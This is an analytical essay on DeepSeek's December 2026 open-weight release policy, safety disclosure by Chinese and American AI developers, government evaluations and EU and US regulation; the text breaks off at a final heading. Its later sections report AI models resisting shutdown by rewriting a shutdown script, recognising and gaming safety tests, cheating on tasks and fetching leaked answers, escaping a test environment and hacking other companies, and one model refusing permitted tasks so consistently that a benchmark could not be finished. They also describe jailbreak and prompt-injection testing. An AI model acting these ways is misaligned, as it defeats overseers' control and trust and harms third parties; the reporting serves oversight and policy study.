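In its twelve-page policy summary of 3 December 2026, DeepSeek repeats that it will keep releasing open weights and sets out when it will not. The summary covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation (such as deceiving people on a large scale), and loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself without permission.

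In each domain, DeepSeek's evaluators must assess what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards in a given channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level, according to the fullest press account, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). One channel is DeepSeek's own website and programming interface, the other is downloadable weights, and a model needs separate approval for each. Liu illustrates the second question with deception, saying that a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so is less dangerous than one that does it unprompted. This distinction is sound for a hosted model but less reassuring for a downloaded one, because the new owner can retrain the model's tendencies.

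Evaluators then compare the model with others and assign it a level in each domain:

- L1: weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can offer the model online and publish the weights once it has passed the ordinary safety assessment.
- L2: at least as strong as the best open-weight model, but weaker than the frontier models that people can reach only through a controlled service. DeepSeek must carry out a red-line analysis, apply safeguards (preferably ones that still work after download), test the model without server filters and consider a staged release.
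- L3: at least as strong as the frontier models. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the red-line analysis finds a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and the company records that margin internally.

DeepSeek's ethics committee must also approve the weights of an L2 or L3 model, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The committee has a chair and two vice-chairs. DeepSeek requires the teams that test models to be independent of the teams that release them.

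The example below illustrates the procedure with an invented model, Heron, and invented scores out of 100. DeepSeek's real comparisons would be less clear-cut, because it relies on expert judgement and has set no fixed numerical limits.

| Risk domain | Heron | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Heron's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 88 | 70 | 85 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological | 66 | 62 | 80 | L2 |
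| Harmful manipulation | 40 | 55 | 60 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 45 | 50 | 65 | L1 |

If a few more harmless subjects were added, the best open-weight model would have a higher average score than Heron, but averages do not affect the decision. TechNode notes that DeepSeek classifies each domain separately, so good results on manipulation cannot make up for a dangerous result on hacking.

DeepSeek would test Heron without its filters, as anyone who downloaded it would receive it. Manipulation and loss of control would raise no special obstacle. For chemistry and biology, evaluators would look for safeguards that survive a download, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, and the committee would have to agree to the release. Cyberattacks would be the hardest risk to judge. Suppose DeepSeek's red line were breaking into well-defended critical systems, and Heron could break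 into only ordinary company networks. Evaluators might count that gap as a safety margin, and the committee could then approve releasing the weights. But if the evaluators thought an attacker could close the gap with a few weeks of fine-tuning, DeepSeek would have to withhold the weights. It could try to remove the capability and test Heron again, or offer Heron only online if the risk there was acceptable.

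The release decision depends on how wide the margin has to be, which outsiders will find hard to check. DeepSeek has not promised to publish the full margin analyses for its strongest models, according to ChinaTechNews. It has promised a model card with every general-purpose release, which must confirm that the assessment took place, summarise the results and give the reasons for releasing the model. Outsiders can check that summary against the published weights. They cannot do so for a model that DeepSeek withholds, but withholding a model needs less checking than releasing one.

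The policy would probably not have affected DeepSeek's latest models. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned but could not revise or veto, found the model's dangerous capabilities to be below those of both the best open-weight and the best closed models in all the domains it tested. That seems to make V4 Pro an L1 model in all of them. DeepSeek therefore adopted strict rules for leading models when it did not have one, much as the delegates of 1899 banned gas shells that nobody had yet developed. The rules will constrain DeepSeek when it trains a model that is ahead of its open-weight rivals, which is also when it will most want to publish it.

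### A yardstick that moves

DeepSeek's levels measure a model's ability in a domain relative to its rivals. A model is L1 if it is less capable than the strongest open-weight model, L2 if it at least matches that model but is less capable than the strongest closed model, and L3 if it at least matches the strongest closed model. Nobody can recall published weights, so the threshold for L2 can rise but never fall. The threshold for L3 normally rises too. A model's level can therefore drop over time even though the model, and what a criminal could do with it, stays the same.

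Heron was L3 for cyberattacks with a score of 88. If another company published a model that scored 90 six months later, while the best closed model reached 95, Heron would become L1 for cyberattacks. Its L2 rating in chemistry and biology would still require a red-line analysis and the committee's approval, but its hacking ability no longer would.

One careless developer is enough to bring this about, but it could also happen with careful ones. Suppose two companies follow DeepSeek's rules faithfully, and one approves an L2 model after a close decision. Everything weaker than that model is now L1 for the other company, whose next L2 model will raise the L1 threshold again. Each step may look small and reasonable, but after several steps the strongest downloadable model may be one that neither company would have approved at the start.

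The defence of a relative standard rests on marginal risk. If criminals can already download a better hacking model, Heron adds little to what they can do, and withholding it would hurt only legitimate users. That argument is strong for a single release of a plainly inferior model, but weaker if the new model is cheaper to run or easier to retrain, since it may then reach many more attackers. DeepSeek seems to be aware of the problem. 程 reports that its evaluators must record a release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, and DeepSeek will not release any model whose remaining risk it judges unacceptable. An L1 model could in principle fail on those grounds, but the red-line analysis, the part of the policy that doesn't depend on rivals, begins only at L2.

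GLM-5.3 also shows that the definitions of L1 and L3 can overlap. It outscored two of the best closed models on CyberGym, so once Z.AI had published it, *O* was higher than *F* on that benchmark, at least among those models. A DeepSeek model with a score between the two would have been L1, because it was weaker than the best open-weight model, and also L3, because it was as strong as the closed frontier. A cautious company would apply the stricter level.

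DeepSeek is not the only developer to use such comparisons. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a developer's policy that the model-testing organisation METR hosts on its website, waives a set of security measures for models that are inferior to an open-weight model already on the market. The comparison is better justified there, because stealing a model is pointless if a superior one is free. Fixed thresholds like OpenAI's avoid the drift, but a company that keeps to one while its rivals publish stronger models loses customers and prevents little harm, so it will be under pressure to move the threshold.

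### How one developer can stop a cascade

Whether a developer adopts a safety policy may depend on how many others already have. The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed decisions of this kind in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), with riots as his main example. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. A very small difference in how these thresholds are distributed can decide whether there is a riot at all.

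In a hypothetical group of ten developers with thresholds from 0 to 9, the developer at 0 publishes a safety framework whatever anyone else does. That makes one adopter, which is enough for the developer at 1. There are now two, which is enough for the developer at 2, and so on until all ten have adopted.

Now suppose one developer becomes slightly more reluctant, and its threshold rises from 3 to 4. The developers at 0, 1 and 2 adopt as before, but every remaining developer needs to see at least four others adopt, so adoption stops at three.

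| Adopters so far | Developers willing to adopt, original thresholds | Developers willing to adopt, after one moves from 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 (adoption stops) |
| 4 | 5 | not reached |
| 9 | 10 | not reached |

The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of adopters has fallen from ten to three. Someone who saw only the results would probably conclude that developers in the second group cared much less about safety, which would be wrong for nine of the ten.

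In Granovetter's model, no fixed share of adopters guarantees a cascade, not even the third that Finnemore and Sikkink estimated for states. If the developer with a threshold of 5 had a threshold of 6 instead, adoption would stop at five developers, or half the group. Knowing that twelve companies had frameworks in 2025 therefore does little to help us predict whether the rest will follow, unless we also know how many adopters each of the others would need to see first.

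In this model, persuasion is most valuable at the gap in thresholds. Moving the reluctant developer's threshold back from 4 to 3, perhaps by paying for its testing, would bring in seven companies. If a government spent the same effort on the developer with a threshold of 9, it would achieve nothing, because that developer would join anyway in a full cascade and is out of reach in a stalled one. Thresholds can also work in reverse, so a well-known early adopter that weakened its policy could lead others to do the same.

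Real developers differ from Granovetter's crowd in ways that make the arithmetic less reliable. They don't count every adopter equally, and DeepSeek's decision will probably influence Moonshot more than a new policy at G42 would. They can adopt a norm partially, as Z.AI did when it delayed one model but not a related one. Companies that act one after another may also all be responding to the same event rather than imitating each other. Z.AI delayed GLM-5.3, Moonshot limited Kimi and DeepSeek published its levels within about four months, during which models everywhere became much better at hacking.

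### Why DeepSeek and Z.AI acted

Emulation explains the form of these policies fairly well. The Chinese commitments reuse phrases from Seoul, and DeepSeek's model cards and outside evaluation follow practices that American companies established. The staged release that DeepSeek must consider at L2 also resembles what Z.AI had done a few months earlier. But besides changing the test conditions, DeepSeek tied the release of weights to three levels of comparison with other companies' models. American frameworks do not do this, and an addition of that size is closer to learning. Emulation also explains the timing poorly, since DeepSeek had American examples to copy for three years.

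Reputation gives Chinese developers reasons both to be careful and to be open. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* says that open release brings Chinese start-ups attention when they are seeking investment and talent. A company that stopped publishing weights would lose some of that attention, which helps to explain why DeepSeek presented a policy of restrictions as a reaffirmation of openness. Z.AI's delay was also good publicity. On the day it announced that its model was too good at hacking for immediate release, it also published the flaws its models had found and offered free scans to open-source projects. The concern may be sincere, but a two-week delay sacrifices so little that it is weak evidence of that.

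Customers may plausibly have influenced DeepSeek's policy, but there is little direct evidence that they did. The policy's four domains are almost exactly the four risks that the European Code of Practice requires developers to examine, and the policy, like the European law, is about "systemic" risk. This may mean DeepSeek hopes to satisfy European buyers or regulators. ChinaTechNews notes that organisations under the EU's AI Act may still have to test downloaded models themselves. Customers also have less power over DeepSeek than over Chinese DNA suppliers, because many of DeepSeek's users download the model for free and the company loses no income if they leave.

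The expectation of Chinese regulation fits the timing best. Singer notes that an earlier pledge by the same industry alliance, in 2019 and 2020, became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so Chinese companies have reason to expect a voluntary code to become law. In the summer of 2026, the Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to a Reuters report described by CNAS (2026), an American security think tank. The options included barring public release altogether, and Z.AI announced its delay within weeks.

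That August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) described an emerging official plan with three tiers. Developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China. DeepSeek published its own three levels four months later, about two months after the government proposed export controls. The committee also has a domestic precedent, because China's 2023 research ethics rules already required review committees to have at least seven members, the minimum that DeepSeek chose.

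A company in this position gains by writing rules before the government does. It can show officials that it can manage the risk, and it may get a standard it can accept. DeepSeek's L3 is milder than the official top tier in an important respect, since DeepSeek could withhold a model's weights and still sell access to it abroad, which a rule confining the model to China would forbid. The evidence for this motive is circumstantial, and DeepSeek may also have been influenced by the commissioned evaluation and by OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements that they were slowing down, which came in the same months. But this motive best explains why DeepSeek acted in December 2026 and not in 2024 or 2025.

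If that is right, how long the policy lasts depends a good deal on the Chinese government. If the government decided to promote open weights unconditionally, the main reason for L3 would disappear, and DeepSeek could easily revise its policy. If DeepSeek instead kept L3 and withheld the weights of a model that Moonshot or Z.AI would have released, that would be much better evidence that it had adopted the norm for its own sake.

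## Do adopters do what they publish? Tests, disclosure and safeguards

DeepSeek's policy is too new to have governed the release of a leading model, so for now the best guide to its effect is what developers have done about earlier promises. In their classic paper *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many rules and departments because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them, even when these get in the way of the work. Organisations often respond by keeping the formal structure and letting staff carry on as before, which is known as decoupling. Schools, which both men studied, check teachers' certificates carefully but seldom check what happens in the classroom.

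A company's practice can differ from its published policy without anyone lying. In Meyer and Rowan's account, managers keep goals vague, avoid inspections that might embarrass someone and trust professionals to do their jobs. Frontier safety frameworks share some of these features, since their thresholds are often loosely worded and few outsiders can check the tests. A framework is therefore weak evidence that it changes what a company does. The results a company publishes for each model are better evidence, as are the findings of outsiders who test the models themselves.

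### Published test results

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, looked for safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published result to a specific model in 31 cases, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine of the 857 models, or 1.1%, had a result available by launch day. The firm found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

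The 3.6% figure understates disclosure for the models that matter. The nine companies released about 95 models each in less than six years, and most of those can't have been flagships. A developer that released one powerful model in twenty sizes and variants, and published thorough results for the largest, would score 5%. The count also begins years before these companies had promised anything. If only one release in ten was important enough to need a published test, and all 31 results belong to those 86 or so models, the share would rise to 36%. Almost two-thirds of the important models would still have no published results.

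The timing of results is more informative than the headline figure. Of the 31 results, 22 came out after launch, and minor releases don't distort that ratio because it covers only models for which someone published results. Late results can help customers choose between models, but for an open-weight model they arrive after the weights have been released, which nobody can reverse. The Chinese companies' pledges of December 2024 set no deadline for publishing results.

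A company may have tested a model even if it published no results. When DeepSeek released V3.2, outsiders could not tell whether it had tested the model for safety at all. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised this silence, though it judged the model probably too weak to be dangerous. Some Chinese models do go through tests that the public hears little about. In July 2025 CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", according to ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI. But CAICT anonymises most of the results it reports, so a hospital choosing a model usually can't find out which ones did badly.

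Foreign governments run some of the tests for which developers publish no results. Z.AI published nothing on how well GLM-5.2 resists hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads for its user. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) therefore tested this by hiding malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. It tried 31 publicly known attacks and used whichever worked best against each model, as a real attacker would. A developer could have run the same test before release, because the attacks were public.

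SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies, so its figures cannot show that Chinese developers disclose less than American ones. American companies also release many small models and variants, so counting all their releases would probably give a low percentage too. A fair comparison has to be based on each company's flagship model.

### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closest to such a comparison. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains and sent each company a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.AI answered it. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew best against fixed standards and chose their own weights for the indicators. The overall score is the average of the six domain grades, with an A worth 4 points and an F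 worth 0.

| Company | Country | Overall score | Published framework | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | Yes | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | Yes | C+ | C |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | Yes | D+ | D- |
| Z.AI | China | 0.88 | No | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | No | F | C- |
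| xAI | United States | 0.65 | Yes | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | No | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | No | F | F |

The last three companies in the table, one each from the United States, China and Europe, failed overall. DeepSeek's grade predates its policy of December 2026. The entry for Z.AI contradicts the institute's record of December 2025, which listed the company's framework as published and partly implemented. It is very hard to establish whether Z.AI follows a framework when it is unclear whether the framework exists.

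xAI is the clearest case of decoupling in the table. It has a framework, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes it as unusually reliant on quantitative benchmarks. Numerical limits ought to be harder to wriggle out of than words like "meaningful". But according to the Future of Life Institute, no procedure connects a breach of xAI's limits to a decision about releasing the model, and the company provided no data on whether its models can speed up AI research. Z.AI scored higher without any framework.

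The leading companies also have gaps, which is why none of them got more than a C+ for risk assessment. No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the experts graded. Such a trial compares how far people get on a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for one, with and without the model's help. It is the most direct way to find out whether a model makes novices more dangerous, and OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on whether it does. Independent audits of companies' safety tests were almost as rare. OpenAI also disclosed that its staff had been using the model widely for some time before outside testers finished checking it. This may not have broken a promise, because OpenAI's framework promises safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level.

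Critics object that such indexes reward companies for publishing. The institute largely agrees, acknowledging that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice and that it has to assume official reports are true. Two of the six domains, safety frameworks and information sharing, grade published material almost by definition, and they make up a third of the overall score. Leaving them out and averaging the other four letter grades lowers every company's score but hardly changes the order. Alibaba overtakes Z.AI, and xAI falls level with DeepSeek.

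That does not fully answer the objection, because the risk assessment grade also depends largely on the tests a company discloses. The current harms grade depends least on disclosure, since it relies on outsiders' benchmarks and documented incidents. Z.AI and Alibaba got a C- there, ahead of both Meta and xAI. Some of the reasons have little to do with catastrophic risk, since the experts marked Meta down over children's safety and xAI over sexual images of real people. Still, a company can get an F for risk assessment and a C- for current harms, so part of the gap between Chinese and American companies comes from how much they disclose.

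### Trying the safeguards

Government testers can find out what a model will do regardless of what its developer discloses. In July 2026 the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, then Moonshot's newest model, titled *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It appeared a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the company's deadline for publishing the weights.

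Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which consists of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, had scored 24%. Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any program on the target machine. The strongest models managed it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The testers also tried Kimi K3 on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. Taking over the network requires 32 steps in sequence, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The network had no defenders and raised no alarms, so UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended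 businesses once someone had given it access to their networks.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the filters around the American models, which are on in the public versions, to measure the models' full ability. The evaluation therefore compares how capable the models are, but it tests only Kimi K3's safeguards.

The findings do not seem to have delayed the release of the weights, which were public by early August. Moonshot's decision to release them was defensible, given how far the model was behind the leaders. But under the rules DeepSeek adopted in December, Kimi K3 would have been classed as L2 for cyberattacks, and a committee would have had to approve the release of its weights. Moonshot did not restrict Kimi's use for cyberattacks until October.

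SaferAI, a non-profit that also rates companies' frameworks, directly compared how GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 responded to tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with possible military uses. GLM-5.2 refused none, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports. Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark. Refusing everything also causes problems for defenders, as Hugging Face found when it investigated its break-in. But in biology, a model that refuses nothing helps defenders little relative to the help it gives attackers.

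Closed models also vary widely. The same article reports that another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on almost any subject) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can at least block a jailbreak once they learn of it.

Chinese open-weight models also differ from one another more than SaferAI's test of a single model might suggest. Holistic AI, which sells tools for managing AI risk, tried to talk a group of older models into producing harmful content, and TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* gives the share of attempts each one resisted. MiniMax M2, a Chinese open-weight model, resisted all of them, as did Claude 4.5. DeepSeek's V3.2 resisted 87%, Moonshot's Kimi K2 42%, and two Alibaba models 84% and 32%. A vendor's test of models that their makers have since replaced is weak evidence about today's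 products. But it does show that a Chinese developer could train an open-weight model to refuse about as reliably as a leading American model, although someone could later retrain it to comply.

Chinese developers put more consistent effort into the restrictions that Chinese law demands. In late 2025 CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, another Moonshot model, repeated the Communist Party's positions on about 26% of sensitive questions in Chinese and 7% in English. Chinese-language training data would produce some of that difference without any effort by Moonshot, but the pattern is what one would expect if the company worked hardest on the rules its government enforces, especially in Chinese, the language officials read. CAISI did not report on the model's safeguards against misuse.

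### How models behave when nobody asks for harm

Besides helping a user who wants something dangerous, a model can misbehave unprompted, for instance by resisting shutdown or cheating on a task. A developer that takes its own framework seriously should want to know how often that happens. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to assess DeepSeek V4 Pro for this, and in November 2026 Concordia reported that the model rewrote a shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them.

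Both figures are less reliable than they look. Concordia AI warns that the model often recognised this test as a test. It is unclear whether this raised or lowered the measured rate. The model may have behaved better because it was being tested, in which case the true rate is higher than 40%. But it may also have treated the scenario as fiction and played the part of a machine trying to preserve itself, in which case the true rate is lower.

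Models from developers other than DeepSeek also recognise safety tests. Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, adapted an Anthropic test that places models in invented situations where someone threatens their goals or their continued operation. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, published by The Next Web, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for recognising that it was being evaluated. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within months. As models get better at recognising tests, a developer that runs every test in its framework in good faith can still learn less from them each year.

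The rest of Concordia AI's results are more reliable, because they involve deliberate attacks and do not depend on fooling the model. When testers kept adjusting their jailbreaks, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails improved its resistance to attack by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models with guardrails on, but broke safety rules much more often without them.

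DeepSeek deserves some credit for the assessment, because it agreed in advance to a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and the published results include some that reflect badly on the company. This is a good sign that its procedures now incorporate the norm. However, the testers used DeepSeek's online service, so they could not examine the model's internals or the company's own records. One commissioned test is also much weaker evidence than regular testing of every release would be.

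Concordia AI also runs a platform that monitors leading Chinese and foreign models. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold. Both findings can be true if models become more dangerous faster than their safeguards improve. But some of the increase may be due to a change of method, because Concordia AI introduced a new version of the platform in July.

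American models can do just as badly on unprompted misbehaviour. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tried in the same environment. Two incidents came to light within three days in August 2026. A Meta model, Muse Spark 1.1, got onto the internet during an evaluation and exploited a flaw at another company. Kimi K3 found a leak in its test environment and fetched the answers to its assignment from the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Last Week in AI, Meta disclosed its own model's escape, while a security company called Frontier Security reported Kimi K3's.

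### Origin, openness and the individual company

A developer's country predicts how much it discloses. The five American companies in the safety index average 1.78 points, and the three Chinese ones average 0.74. All five American companies had published a framework by June 2026, and none of the Chinese ones had. But the American scores range from 0.65 to 2.66, which is wider than the gap between the two national averages. xAI, for example, is American but does not test its models carefully.

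The effect of a company's country is also hard to separate from the effect of openness, because the Chinese companies in the index are all known for open-weight models and the American leaders sell mostly closed ones. Mistral, a European company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice and is known for open-weight models, scored below all three Chinese companies. It should have scored closer to the American leaders if nationality and the surrounding law were what mattered. This suggests that being Chinese is not the main reason for weak disclosure, but it does not establish that openness is the reason, since Mistral is also much smaller than Google or OpenAI and has less money for testing. Some of SemiAnalysis's nine companies, such as ByteDance and Baidu, keep many of their best models closed, so breaking down the 31 published results by type of release would reveal more about the effect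 of openness than comparing countries would.

Whether a model's weights are open matters most for safeguards against misuse. The best evidence is the test of V4 Pro with and without guardrails, which changed only the protection around the model and kept the weights, developer and country the same. Developers can still test open-weight models before release, as OpenAI did in 2025 by attacking its own.

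The individual company is the best predictor of whether a developer runs dangerous-capability tests, gives outsiders access and lets anyone delay a launch. It is a weaker predictor of how any one model behaves, as the gap between Alibaba's two jailbreak scores suggests. A company can also follow its framework sincerely and still release a model that misbehaves in ways the framework does not cover, which is a different failure from the one Meyer and Rowan described. For example, the three areas that OpenAI tracks do not include cheating on software tasks.

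Customers and regulators therefore need test results for each model in the form people will use. Outsiders can use SemiAnalysis's method to check whether DeepSeek publishes the model cards it has promised, and the company's next few releases should show fairly soon whether it does.

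## Access to regulated markets: European and American law

A government that cannot give orders to a foreign company can still set conditions for selling in its own market. If the market is valuable enough, the company may accept the conditions and find it simplest to meet them everywhere. The European Union and California now require some AI developers to assess catastrophic risks, and both laws can apply to companies based elsewhere. But a company that gives its models away has less to lose from being shut out of a market than one that sells them.

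### California's cars and the Brussels effect

California limited car emissions in the 1960s, before the federal government did, and Congress let it keep stricter standards than the rest of the country. Carmakers could not afford to give up the largest state market, so they met the standards, often by building a separate version for California. Congress later let other states adopt California's rules, and in 1990 it moved the national standards closer to California's. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). He also described it in Europe, where German carmakers, which already built cleaner cars for American buyers, were more willing to accept strict limits than French and Italian rivals that sold few cars in the United States.

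The cars illustrate two ways one market's rules can spread. Companies can change their products worldwide, as Apple did when it put the charging port that EU law requires on iPhones everywhere, or other governments can copy the law. Copying had more effect on cars, since carmakers were willing to build two versions for years.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, studied both processes in the EU's case. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU can export its rules without other countries' cooperation, and identified five conditions for this:

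- Market size: foreign companies would lose more by leaving the market than by complying.
- Regulatory capacity: the government has the staff, expertise and penalties to enforce its rules.
- Strict rules: the government is willing to demand more than others do, so a product that satisfies it is legal almost everywhere.
- Targets that cannot move: the rules protect people who stay put, such as consumers, and not capital, which can leave for a laxer country.
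- Products that companies cannot split by market: making one version for everyone is cheaper or easier than making several.

With cars, California met the first four conditions but only partly met the fifth. It had a huge market, its own engineers and tough standards, and few drivers would move to another state to buy a dirtier car.

### What the EU requires of the largest models

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly those that match the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if it took less computation to train but has equivalent capabilities. The law firm Pinsent Masons discusses this power in connection with DeepSeek.

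That power could matter a great deal for Chinese developers, which have often trained strong models with relatively little compute. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token (piece of text), times the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, equates the threshold with about 70 billion parameters, which would wrongly place V3 far above it.

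The EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of American and international rules. These developers must also meet the requirements for all general-purpose models, such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. The Act applies wherever a company is established, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes, and a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

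Under the EU AI Act, a developer that supplies a model free of charge, including by direct download, can still be placing it on the European market if the supply is part of a commercial activity. A company that publishes a model's weights to win customers for its paid service would find it hard to argue that the release was not commercial.

Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements because other companies can inspect a published model. But they can learn little from the weights about whether the developer tested whether the model would help with pathogens, and the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. DeepSeek's permissive MIT licence may exempt it from some documentation for a small model, but it would still have to do the risk assessment for a leading one.

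The Act describes these duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. Signatories promise, among other things, to have outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 full signatories as of September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign on the grounds that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". No major Chinese developer has signed.

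A company that refuses the Code must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does. The safety chapter also affects fewer companies than the list suggests. In a statement published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, drafters of the chapter wrote that they had assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers.

### The first months of enforcement

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models and order changes. It can also have a model taken off the market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

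The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to describe how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor use after release. An open-weight developer can describe such monitoring only for its own service. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for not replying.

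*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the requests went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission has not named the companies, so we don't know whether any are Chinese. In October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other companies, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers disputed whether the Act applied to those incidents. If the Act's scope is open to dispute for two American companies with large European businesses, the Act will be even harder to enforce against a company with no European business.

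### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows in January 2027. Both apply to far fewer developers than the European law does. The table is based mostly on CSIS.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
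| Developer's revenue in the previous year | No minimum | At least $500 million for the main duties | At least $500 million |
| Harms covered | Deaths, attacks on infrastructure, violations of rights and others | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Time allowed for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, by severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
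| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

In May 2026, according to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Companies seldom disclose their training compute, so the list probably omits some models, but it provides no evidence that any Chinese developer meets California's threshold. Alibaba would easily meet the revenue test, whereas a start-up with a very capable model might not. To cover cheap Chinese models, a legislator would need a lower threshold or a power like the Commission's. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general propose rules for smaller developers, but lawmakers dropped that clause.

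A developer that publishes its model's weights can still be covered by SB 53. The law defines deployment as making a model available for others to use, copy or modify, which fits an open-weight release, and it does not exempt foreign companies. New York's legislature limited its Act to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, a condition that a popular downloadable model would probably meet.

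A court would still need authority over the developer. Under the US Constitution, a state generally cannot sue a foreign company unless the company has deliberately directed some activity at that state. DeepSeek's paying customers in California would help to show that it had done so. A developer that had only posted a file on a public website would have a much better defence. Even if California won, it would still have to collect the penalty, and courts rarely enforce another country's fines.

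Three bills pending in Congress in December 2026 would let the federal government block dangerous models, according to Transformer. American hosting sites, cloud companies and app stores would have to obey such an order even if the developer ignored it, but sites in China would not have to.

### A Chinese developer with no European office

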